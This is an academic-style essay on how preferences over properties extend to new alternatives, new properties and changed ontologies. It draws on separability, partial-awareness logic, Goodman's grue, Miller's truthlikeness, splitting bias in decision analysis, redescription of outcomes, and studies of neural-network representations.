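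The old extension gives little help in choosing a criterion. If there are m new alternatives, a property could apply to any subset of them, so there are 2ᵐ possible new extensions, and the old one rules out none. In the election where age and experience always went together, adding a single 55-year-old newcomer allows two possible extensions for the property the voter cared about. Adding ten such newcomers allows 1,024 if we know nothing about the criterion, though a voter who cares only about age or only about experience would treat all ten alike.

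If we do have a usable criterion for every salient property, we can work out the combination M(x′) for each new alternative x′. If some old alternative x had the same combination, we can set U′(x′) = U(x). It doesn't matter which such x we pick, because the agent was indifferent among them. So the criteria that let us extend a property-based preference to the new alternatives also let us extend an ordinary utility function, provided that each new alternative has a combination that some old alternative had.

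Properties have an advantage when a new alternative combines them in a new way. Suppose a shop has only ever sold three of the four cakes: healthy only, sweet only and neither, which a customer ranks in that order. The shop then introduces a cake that is both sweet and healthy. A utility function on the three old cakes assigns it no value, and the customer's past choices leave seven possible places for it, counting ties with each old cake. But if the weighing relation is separable, the new cake must come first, because the customer prefers {S} to ∅ and adding H to both sides gives {S, H} > {H}.

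Lancaster's model has the same advantage when a new column is added. This advantage requires a criterion that applies to the new cake and an assumption about how the customer combines properties, and that assumption is often doubtful. A person who thinks sweet cakes should be an indulgence, for example, does not rank the new cake first.

### When a new property joins the list

A new row in Lancaster's table creates a different problem, because the old ranking doesn't include the new property. Suppose the customer who ranks {S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅ starts to notice whether cakes contain nuts, N. There are now eight combinations, and we can assume a cake with each is possible.

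Axiom 2 fixes the order of the four combinations without nuts, since they lack the newly salient property, but it does not limit where the other four go. Ignoring ties, {N} could go in any of five places: above all four old combinations, below them, or in one of the three gaps. The next combination then has six possible places, the next seven and the last eight. The number of possible rankings is

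5 × 6 × 7 × 8 = 8!/4! = 1,680.

Separability rules out most ways of extending the old ranking. Adding nuts to two cakes must not change their order, so {S, H, N} > {H, N} > {S, N} > {N}. There are 70 ways to interleave this list with the old one, but most of them violate separability in other comparisons. For example, {N} can rank above {S} only if {H, N} ranks above {S, H}.

Suppose first that nuts are a good property. {N} may then rank below {S}, between {S} and {H}, or above {H}. Once we know its position, separability settles every comparison except whether the best single property beats the other two together. *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (Beveridge, Calaway and Heysse, 2019), a paper on the mathematics of such orders, points out that this comparison stays open. It can go either way for each of the three positions, so there are six possible rankings. The table shows each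 one from best to worst, and the last column gives example weights that produce it when added up.

| Position of {N} | Open comparison | Ranking | Weights of S, H, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below {S} | {H} > {S, N} | SHN, SH, HN, H, SN, S, N, ∅ | 2, 5, 1 |
| Below {S} | {S, N} > {H} | SHN, SH, HN, SN, H, S, N, ∅ | 4, 5, 2 |
| Between | {H} > {S, N} | SHN, HN, SH, H, SN, N, S, ∅ | 1, 5, 2 |
| Between | {S, N} > {H} | SHN, HN, SH, SN, H, N, S, ∅ | 2, 5, 4 |
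| Above {H} | {S, H} > {N} | SHN, HN, SN, SH, N, H, S, ∅ | 2, 3, 4 |
| Above {H} | {N} > {S, H} | SHN, HN, SN, N, SH, H, S, ∅ | 1, 2, 4 |

If containing nuts is a bad property, then containing no nuts is a good one, and the same argument gives six more rankings, for a total of 12.

The customer could single out one of the 12 rankings by answering at most four questions about pairs of cakes. With 1,680 rankings, it would take at least 11 questions in the worst case. A new property can also require new judgements about the old ones. In the first two rows of the table, nuts matter less than sweetness, and the rankings differ in whether the gap in value between healthy and sweet is larger than the value of nuts. The customer never had to decide how large that gap was when there were only four cakes to rank.

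If a fourth property is added to a strict ranking of eight combinations, Axiom 2 leaves 16!/8! = 518,918,400 possible strict rankings of the resulting 16 combinations. Beveridge and colleagues report only 14 separable rankings of the combinations of four good properties when the order of the single properties is fixed. The new property could take any of four places in that order and could be good or bad, so if the first three properties are good, separability leaves at most 14 × 4 × 2 = 112 rankings.

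An assumption that excludes so much needs good evidence. Dietrich and List do not defend separability in general, and whether a ranking is separable also depends on which features we count as the basic properties. Giving the new property a single weight, as designers of scoring systems often do, can assume even more. According to Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, weights can represent every strict separable ranking for up to four properties, but not always for five. In Maclagan's counterexample, with properties numbered 1 to 5, the ranking has

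{1, 2} > {4}, {1, 4} > {2, 3}, {2, 4} > {1, 5} and {3, 5} > {1, 2, 4}.

No weights could produce these four comparisons. Each property appears equally often on the left and on the right, so adding the comparisons together would imply that a number is greater than itself.

Even Axiom 2 preserves old comparisons only between alternatives that lack the new property. Suppose the baker reveals that all four familiar cakes have always contained nuts. The axiom then preserves none of the comparisons the customer has made, so once nuts are salient, the customer could rank these cakes in any of 24 orders. Axiom 3 would preserve the old order, but it is stronger and leads to separability.

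Axiom 2 also treats a customer who has never thought about nuts as if they had been ranking nut-free cakes. In Jeffrey's theory, the old preference would be about cakes that might or might not contain nuts. Suppose half of all healthy-only cakes contain nuts, and the customer values them at 8 with nuts and 2 without, but values sweet-only cakes at 4 either way. A healthy-only cake is then worth 5 on average, so the customer prefers it to a sweet-only one. If neither cake contains nuts, though, the customer prefers the sweet one, by 4 to 2. Axiom 2 would therefore wrongly apply the old ranking to nut-free cakes, even though that ranking was correct for cakes described without mentioning nuts.

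People often discover new properties in things they have already chosen. Schipper and Zhang (2025), in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc*, model a marriage market in which spouses become aware of attributes that had never occurred to them, and their preferences change as a result. The market becomes stable once no two people would agree to leave their current situations for each other and nobody learns anything new from their marriage. Schipper and Zhang show that people may still be unaware of relevant attributes at that point. A ranking's having lasted for years is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a discovery, because the person may not have made any discoveries in that time.

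### Valuing something without knowing what defines it

The customer who notices nuts can name the new property, but sometimes people know only that such a property exists. For example, someone who has read a magazine article about quantum computers may know that these computers factor large numbers faster than ordinary ones, but may never have heard of the qubit states they rely on. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) develops a logic for people in this position.

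The logic is built from objects, properties and concepts. A property picks out a set of objects in each possible state of the world. A concept is an intension and stands for a formula that combines properties with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "quantum computer" might stand for "is a computer and has QP", where QP is whatever distinguishes quantum computers from ordinary ones.

An agent is partially aware of a concept if they are aware of the concept but not of the properties that define it. A partially aware buyer cannot mention QP, but can know that some property separates quantum computers from other computers. If the buyer knows that every property that could play this role would make a computer better at factoring, they can infer that the actual property does too, without knowing what it is.

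Halpern and Piermont consider three axioms about what the value of an object may depend on:

- **A1.** Two objects with exactly the same properties have the same value, whether or not the agent is aware of those properties.
- **A2.** Two objects have the same value if they share all the properties and concepts that the agent is aware of.
- **A3.** Two objects have the same value if they share all the properties that the agent is aware of, even if they fall under different concepts.

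All three axioms also apply to comparisons between objects in different states. A3 implies the other two. An agent who is aware of everything satisfies all three or none, but one with limited awareness can satisfy some without satisfying all. The table shows whether a buyer may value a quantum computer differently from an ordinary computer that lacks QP but is otherwise identical.

| The buyer is aware of | A1 | A2 | A3 |
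|---|---|---|---|
| QP | May differ | May differ | May differ |
| The concept, but not QP | May differ | May differ | Must be equal |
| Neither | May differ | Must be equal | Must be equal |

A3 resembles Dietrich and List's Axiom 1, with awareness in place of salience. It seems too strict for the buyer in the second row, who has a sensible reason to pay more for a quantum computer. A1 allows preferences that the agent cannot explain. Halpern and Piermont give the example of investors who prefer a stock because other people are buying it and assume it has some good property they don't know about.

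Karni and Vierø (2016) go further in one respect, by letting agents assign utility to consequences that they cannot imagine and that may not exist. Unlike these agents, Halpern and Piermont's buyer can use the concept to ask for one unfamiliar thing and not another.

### A contract for a quantum computer

Halpern and Piermont use contracts to show what a concept can do. A firm wants to sell a computer, and the buyer wants it only if it has a property Q. Neither party is aware of Q. Both are aware of another property, P, and of the concept of a quantum computer, but neither can fully define it. There are three possible states of the world. The buyer cannot rule out any of them, while the firm knows whether it is state 3 but cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart:

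| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer has P | Yes | Yes | No |
| The computer has Q | Yes | No | No |
| "Quantum computer" means | Has P and Q | Has P and Q | Has none of P, Q and R |
| It counts as a quantum computer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The buyer wants it | Yes | No | No |

(R is a property of the buyer's money, and the computer lacks it in every state.) If the parties could name Q, they would agree to a sale on condition that the computer has Q, but they can't write that contract. In state 3, the concept "quantum computer" has a different definition, so a contract for "a quantum computer" would cover a machine the buyer does not want. If the contract instead requires the computer to have P and to be a quantum computer, the sale goes through only in state 1, just as it would if the contract could name Q.

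Halpern and Piermont prove a general result about contracts between two parties who are aware of the same things and consider only a finite number of states possible. If the parties' preferences satisfy A1 and A2, they can write a contract that both will accept and that is efficient in the actual state, meaning that no other trade would make one better off without making the other worse off. If their awareness is also the same in every state that either considers possible, the contract is acceptable and efficient in all of those states. If their preferences also satisfy A3, the contract doesn't have to mention concepts.

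The proof groups together states that the parties cannot tell apart with any sentence they can express. By A2, each party values the objects the same way in every state in a group. For each group, the proof then finds the best mutually acceptable trade and a sentence that picks out the group.

The parties do need to be aware of the same things. Suppose two people each own one object. The first would keep theirs only if it had property P, which it has in state 1, and the second would keep theirs only if it had property Q, which it has in state 3. They should swap only in state 2. But the first person is unaware of Q and cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and the second is unaware of P and cannot tell state 2 from state 1, so neither can propose a contract to swap only in state 2.

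A2 is a substantial assumption too, because it excludes anyone who cares about a difference they cannot express. Halpern and Piermont's introduction describes such a buyer, who suspects that there are two kinds of quantum computer, one with QP and one with QP′, and would want only the first. If the buyer cannot tell the two kinds apart in words, no contract can protect the buyer, and a seller who knows the difference may keep quiet about it. But if the buyer has a further concept, T, that applies to exactly the machines with QP′, the contract can let the buyer return any computer of type T.

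The same approach might help an agent when its theory of physics changes. The programmers could give the agent the concept of diamond and let it treat the definition as still to be discovered, instead of defining diamond in terms of classical atoms. The agent could then value diamonds both before and after it discovers quantum fields. But it would run the same risk as the buyer in state 3, who would have been sold the wrong machine if the contract had relied on the concept alone. P protected the buyer because it was a property that both parties already understood and that happened to separate the good case from the bad one.

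Halpern and Piermont's model does not cover a full replacement of the ontology. Every state contains the same objects, and every agent is aware of all of them, so only properties and concepts can be unfamiliar. The model also takes the definition of each concept in each state as given. Someone whose diamonds turned out to be patterns in quantum fields would still have to decide which patterns count as diamonds.

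## Whether some properties are privileged

With nuts added to the list of properties, separability cut the customer's possible rankings of cakes from 1,680 to 12. That result assumed that sweetness, health and nuts were the right properties to list. If one describes the same eight cakes with other properties, separability rules out different rankings. If nothing favours one list over another, attaching preferences to properties only moves the problem from the list of states to the list of properties.

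### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for scientific prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

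Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define green. For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

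The same puzzle arises for preferences. A person who has always bought green cushions has also always bought grue ones. A weighing relation that puts {green} above ∅ and one that puts {grue} above ∅ agree about every purchase before the date but disagree about later ones. The voter who favoured older, experienced candidates posed a similar problem, but in that case both explanations, age and experience, were ordinary.

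Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. This favours "green" over "grue". It is less useful to an agent that has just adopted a new ontology, because many of the new terms have no record of success yet.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Green things resemble one another and grue things often don't, but similarity may not be enough to pick out the right properties. If similarity means having many properties in common, it depends on which properties we count. The pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting all of them makes every pair of things equally similar.

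Suppose there are n objects and every set of them is the extension of some property, which gives 2ⁿ properties. A set that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair of objects shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

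There are 16 properties for the four cakes, and any two cakes share 4 of them. The sweet healthy cake and the healthy-only cake share "healthy", "healthy or sweet", "healthy or not sweet" and "is one of the four cakes". The sweet healthy cake and the cake that is neither also share 4, although they seem to have nothing in common. These are "sweet if and only if healthy", "healthy or not sweet", "sweet or not healthy" and "is one of the four cakes".

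The theorem has a counterpart for preferences, which we derived ourselves, along with the results on separability below. Each cake has exactly 8 of the 16 properties, so an agent who gave all 16 equal weight would be indifferent among the cakes. To prefer one cake to another, the agent must care about some properties more than others. Watanabe similarly concluded that people classify things as similar because they treat some properties as more important, and that logic alone doesn't determine which.

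### Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan

Keeping the list short does not solve the problem, because different short lists can describe the same facts. David Miller showed this in 1974, when he argued against measuring how close a theory is to the truth by counting its errors. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Miller calls weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

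The ordinary list (hot, rainy, windy) and Miller's list (hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan) can each describe any weather. The table compares three false theories with the truth.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Errors on the ordinary list | Errors on Miller's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Theory A | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 |
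| Theory B | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Theory C | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 |

Theory A ranks best of the three on the ordinary list and worst on Miller's. We can't reject Miller's list for using compounds of the ordinary terms, because the ordinary terms can also be defined as compounds of Miller's. For example, weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

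The same recoding affects an agent who adds up good properties. Suppose a farmer who grows rice and runs a windmill gives one point each to heat, rain and wind. Her ranking is separable on the ordinary list. Here are four kinds of weather, with the properties they have on each list:

| Weather | Ordinary list | Miller's list | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | {hot, rainy, windy} | {hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan} | 3 |
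| Hot, dry, windy | {hot, windy} | {hot, Arizonan} | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, still | {rainy} | {Arizonan} | 1 |
| Cold, dry, still | ∅ | {Minnesotan, Arizonan} | 0 |

On Miller's list, adding "Minnesotan" to {hot, Arizonan} improves the weather, but adding it to {Arizonan} makes it worse, so the ranking is not separable. Minnesotan weather is rainy when it is hot and dry when it is cold, so anyone who always likes rain must like Minnesotan weather on hot days and dislike it on cold ones. The same goes for wind and Arizonan weather. A person's ranking is separable on both lists only if they care about heat alone or are indifferent between all kinds of weather.

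Recoding can also make a ranking separable. The eater from earlier who wanted sweet cakes to be an indulgence ranked {S} > {S, H} > {H} > ∅, which is not separable. But suppose we replace "healthy" with "exactly one of sweet and healthy". If sweet has a weight of 2 and the new property a weight of 1, the four cakes score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the order the eater ranked them. We can do something similar for any strict ranking of 4, 8 or 16 alternatives by numbering them from 0 upwards, starting with the worst, writing the numbers in binary, and treating each digit as a property. So unless the list of properties is fixed, any strict ranking of these alternatives can be made separable.

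Dietrich and List's weaker Axiom 2 also depends on the list and, unlike separability, even on whether the list contains a property or its opposite. If the customer starts to notice "contains nuts", the axiom preserves the old ranking of cakes without nuts. If we list the property as "nut-free" instead, the axiom preserves the old ranking of cakes *with* nuts, since those lack the new property.

A ranking of full combinations of properties survives Miller's recoding, because each combination from one list matches exactly one from the other. But we can predict little about new cases from such a ranking unless we add an assumption like separability, and then the predictions depend on which list we chose.

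### Splitting an attribute in two

People's stated priorities also depend on how a list divides things up. The evidence comes from decision analysis, in which an analyst helps people compare complicated options, such as plans for managing a river. The usual model gives each option the score

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ measures how good the option is on attribute i and the weights wᵢ add up to one. If the analyst replaces "noise" with "noise by day" and "noise by night", the two new weights should add up to the old weight for noise.

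Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this with lists that covered the same three objectives but described them with three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods of finding the weights, though it was somewhat smaller with methods that inferred them from judgements about whole options. Weber and colleagues suggested that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient.

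Researchers call this the splitting bias. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives figures from a later experiment with two objectives. When participants weighted the objectives directly, one had an average weight of 0.47. When they weighted its four parts along with the other objective's two parts, the weights of the four parts totaled 0.64.

But such averages can mislead. One participant included in them was nearly consistent, giving the objective a weight of 0.77 directly and 0.79 through its parts. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights. An objective with more parts can therefore have a larger average total even if few individuals are biased. But individuals are inconsistent too. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value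 trees* (2001), the published account of the experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight.

Pöyhönen's explanation is that people choose numbers that reflect only how the attributes rank in importance, and the analyst then rescales these numbers to add up to one. Suppose someone gives the least important attribute 10 points and adds 10 for each rank above it. With cost first, noise second and scenery third, noise gets 20 points out of 60, or 33%. If noise is split into noise by night and noise by day, and these rank second and third, they get 30 and 20 points out of 100, so noise rises to 50%. But if cost is split instead, and each part seems less important than noise or scenery, the two parts get 20 and 10 points out of 100, so cost falls from 50% to 30%.

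Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea to estimate the bias and correct for it. Suppose two objectives deserve equal weight, but the list divides one of them into four parts. Equal weights for the five items would give that objective 80% instead of 50%. Someone who adjusts halfway towards 50% would give it 65%.

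Warning people about the bias doesn't always help. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and gave participants instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided the bias. Nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. Some of the students seem to have treated the task as an exercise in calculating consistent numbers, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*

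Marttunen and colleagues report that all five splitting experiments they reviewed found differences between split and unsplit weights. They also looked at 61 real applications in energy and environmental planning and found a different pattern. Most of these used hierarchical weighting, in which people first divide the weight among broad objectives and then divide each objective's share among its parts. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights suitable for the comparison, the average part had more weight in the objective with the fewest parts than in the one with the most. For example, if people give two objectives 50% each, and the first has two parts and the second has five, the parts average 25% in the first and 10% in the second.

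This might reflect what people wanted, because nobody knows their true weights, and each part of a longer list may matter less. But it fits the experiments in one respect. An analyst who asks about all the parts at once favours the objective with more parts, while an analyst who starts with the broad objectives favours the individual parts of the shorter list.

Most of this evidence consists of numbers that people state, which may be a poor guide to their preferences. Evidence from choices is harder to dismiss. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015), in *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects*, note that studies have reversed people's choices by splitting events or attributes. In Guhling and Römeis's *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (2026), participants chose between gambles displayed in a table, with real money at stake. Splitting an event into two made people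 about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble that did better in that event. Further splits had smaller effects.

Dietrich and List could say that splitting an attribute makes more properties salient while the weighing relation stays the same. That would explain a change in choices, but it would also make the stable weighing relation less useful, because to predict a choice we would need to know how the person had divided the attributes, even when no new facts were involved.

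### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Every set of things is the extension of some property, but only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and natural properties help determine what causes what. One aim of fundamental physics is to list the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms, so green, though not fundamental, is more natural than grue.

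Lewis also applied this to desires. People's behaviour never shows conclusively what they want, so an interpreter should favour explanations that use natural properties. For example, everything someone has done may fit both a desire for a long life and a desire to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The interpreter should attribute the first desire to them because it is much more natural.

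For the weather example, the corresponding reply is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" mark real divisions in nature and Miller's terms don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that if we don't know which properties are natural, we can't estimate how close any theory is to the truth. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. Theories A and B differ only about rain, so A should be closer to the truth whatever else is true. But if Miller's list turns out to be the natural one, B may be closer, as it is when the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A defender could answer that we can find evidence of which properties are natural, such as whether they play a part in causes and effects.

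An agent that added up only natural properties would face a similar problem, since it could not compare its options until it knew which properties were natural. Worse, a revolution in fundamental physics might change which properties count as natural, and the agent's values were supposed to survive that kind of change. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents might provide a test of privilege that depends less on fundamental physics.

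Naturalness is also better for excluding grue than for settling harder cases. It doesn't determine whether the voter should care about age or experience, or whether the diamond maximizer should count atoms or weigh them. And people value many things, such as politeness, that would take a very long time to define in terms of mass and charge.

The philosopher Pavel Tichý instead denied, in 1978, that the two lists describe the same possibilities. On his view, "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" don't express the same proposition, so theories can be close on one list and far apart on the other without contradiction. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth stay the same under translation. If the same holds for preferences, a farmer's values belong to a particular set of concepts and needn't look simple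 in any other. That seems reasonable for one farmer at one time, but if she adopts new concepts, she still has to decide how her values apply to them.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

Decision theorists have a similar argument about outcomes. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake, and so seems to prefer the medium slice to the small one when there is also a large slice, but the small one to the medium when there isn't. The contradiction disappears if we redescribe the medium slice as "the second largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second. But Dietrich and List pointed out that redescription without limits can make any behaviour look consistent.

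John Broome proposed that outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to avoid greed, so a theorist may distinguish taking the largest slice of cake from taking the second largest. But the theorist may not distinguish a cake on a blue plate from the same cake on a white one if nothing could justify preferring one to the other.

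Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find the word "rational" ambiguous. Calling the preference rational could mean that it is coherent with the guest's other attitudes, or that politeness is justified here. Decision theorists usually want to judge only coherence. If they do, the rule can excuse someone who was simply inconsistent, as the philosopher James Dreier objected. Another guest might make the same two choices through carelessness, and would not be rational just because a polite person would have chosen the same slices.

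Baccelli and Mongin think it better to distinguish outcomes when the person actually prefers one to the other. This rule is hard to apply because the theorist has to find out whether the person notices the distinction and cares about it. A third rule distinguishes outcomes by the properties the person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, since those properties are the reasons for the person's preferences.

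### Can regret explain the Allais paradox?

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that redescriptions are often too sketchy to assess. Their best example is a problem the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In a common version, someone draws a ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 and wins the amount shown, in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
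| Safe, first choice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky, first choice | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe, second choice | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky, second choice | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose the safe option first and the risky option second. But within each choice, balls 12–100 give the same prize under both options, and each option's prizes for balls 1–11 are the same in both choices. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a person should ignore prizes that the options have in common, and so should pick the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

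A defender of the principle can say that winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome in the two choices. In the first, the person has given up a certain fortune and will feel regret. In the second, they would probably have won nothing anyway. If the two outcomes are "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret", the principle no longer applies.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this leaves out other regrets, such as the regret of someone who plays safe, draws ball 5 and misses out on 500 million. They therefore try a full theory, in which regret is the difference in utility between what a person gets and the best they could have got with the same ball. A person who minimizes their largest possible regret compares u(500) − u(100) for the safe option with u(100) − u(0) for the risky one. Neither difference changes between the two choices, so the person picks the safe option both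 times or the risky option both times. The theory obeys the sure-thing principle but doesn't explain the choices Allais thought reasonable.

Disappointment, by contrast, depends on how a result compares with what the person expected from the same gamble. The risky option has an expected prize of 139 million in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the first. This difference can explain Allais's pair of choices, but only by violating the principle that the redescription was meant to preserve.

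Baccelli and Mongin conclude that each redescription needs its own test. They find redescription more promising for Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about urns with unknown contents, where the theorist redescribes the possible states as well as the outcomes.

### Schwarz's reply

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz argues that economists and philosophers are mostly talking about different things. Economists want a theory that predicts what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods. Philosophers want to know how someone should act given their goals, whatever those are, so they need outcomes to include everything that matters to the person, such as politeness or regret. Schwarz sees no reason to treat a list of material goods as the correct description and everything else as a redescription.

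Schwarz also rejects Broome's limit. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's limit, x and y have the same utility, so the person violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks the person is acting sensibly on an irrational desire, and that a theory of choice should be able to represent that desire even though we should criticize it.

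Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the theory, since someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way. To predict behaviour, he would keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function.

This is a good defence of redescription as a way to represent what someone cares about, but it is less helpful with a new ontology. To list the outcomes in the new terms, we would need to know which differences matter to the person, which is what we were trying to find out. Broome's rule has a similar limitation. Under it, the diamond maximizer's programmers should distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14 if a preference between them would be justified, but the rule doesn't determine whether it would be.

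### Letting the agent's reasons choose the list

The remaining reply is that the properties on the list need no metaphysical privilege, because the list only has to contain the agent's reasons. Dietrich and List take roughly this view when they include the properties that could plausibly affect someone's choices. The farmer thinks about rain because rice needs water, and never about whether the weather is Minnesotan.

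We can test this by supposing that she installs irrigation and stops caring about rain. On the ordinary list, one weight falls from 1 to 0 and the others stay the same. On Miller's list, "Minnesotan" stops being good on hot days and bad on cold ones, and nothing on the list explains why the two changes happen together. The ordinary list therefore describes her reasons better, even though both lists fit her original ranking.

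This seems the most convincing answer to grue and Minnesotan weather, but it works only where the agent has reasons, and the voter may never have considered whether age or experience mattered. The splitting experiments also suggest that some priorities form only when somebody presents a list, so an analyst who asks for a person's reasons may influence the answer.

It also works better for means, such as rain wanted for the rice, than for ends, because someone who values warmth for its own sake has no further purpose to check.

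## Evidence from trained AI models

A modern AI system learns its internal features from training data instead of being given a list of properties. If every well-trained network learned the same features, that would be a practical reason to treat them as privileged, because designers could attach values to them and expect to find them again in the next model. Experiments on trained systems also bear on the separate hope that a system taught the reasons behind its values will apply them in more new situations than one taught only by example.

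This evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared different networks, or put one network into unfamiliar situations. Neither approach involves replacing the basic terms in which a system describes the world, as physicists did with atoms, and then checking what the system values.

### Do different networks converge?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learned from. The name compares pictures and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things.

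The numbers in two networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar. They took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average share of these ten neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, though most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

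Even a perfect score would not identify any shared property. If we treat each list of numbers as coordinates and rotate them all together, every input keeps its neighbours while the individual numbers change. Two networks could therefore give every input the same neighbours even if no single number stands for the same thing in both.

Later tests have had mixed results. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, with one another and with vision and language models. The comparisons used EEG recordings from six people watching a television series, and the vision and language models were given the same material. EEG models whose representations carried more information about standard EEG measures were more alike, as the hypothesis predicts, but larger models were not consistently more alike than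 smaller ones. The more informative EEG models also resembled language models more closely in overall structure, but they did not consistently resemble vision models more. Comparisons of neighbours across the different kinds of data showed no consistent trend.

An average over many inputs can also hide disagreement about particular ones. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how far vision models agree about a single picture. Choosing pictures by this measure changed how well vision models and language models matched. This matters for values because the doubtful cases are usually rare. The theorems on natural latents had a similar weakness, since the room with the supersonic wind was too improbable to affect them.

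### Dictionaries of features

To attach a value to a feature, someone first has to find the feature inside the network. This was hard to do by looking at individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network's layers, because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

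Researchers try to undo this packing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the internal states of the first. It learns a dictionary of n directions, d₁ to dₙ, and approximates each internal state a as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant and training keeps most of the strengths fᵢ at zero. Each state then becomes a short list of active features, rather like the set M(x) of salient properties in Dietrich and List's theory. The researcher chooses n, the size of the dictionary.

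In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested in two ways whether a large enough dictionary would give a complete list of basic features, as some researchers had hoped. In the first test, which they call stitching, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the smaller dictionary's approximation when added, so that dictionary must have been missing something.

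In the other test, Leask and colleagues checked whether the features in a large dictionary are basic. They trained another sparse autoencoder on the dictionary's own directions and found that many features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Since small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain compound features, no size avoids both problems. They suggest looking for another method or choosing whatever size suits the task.

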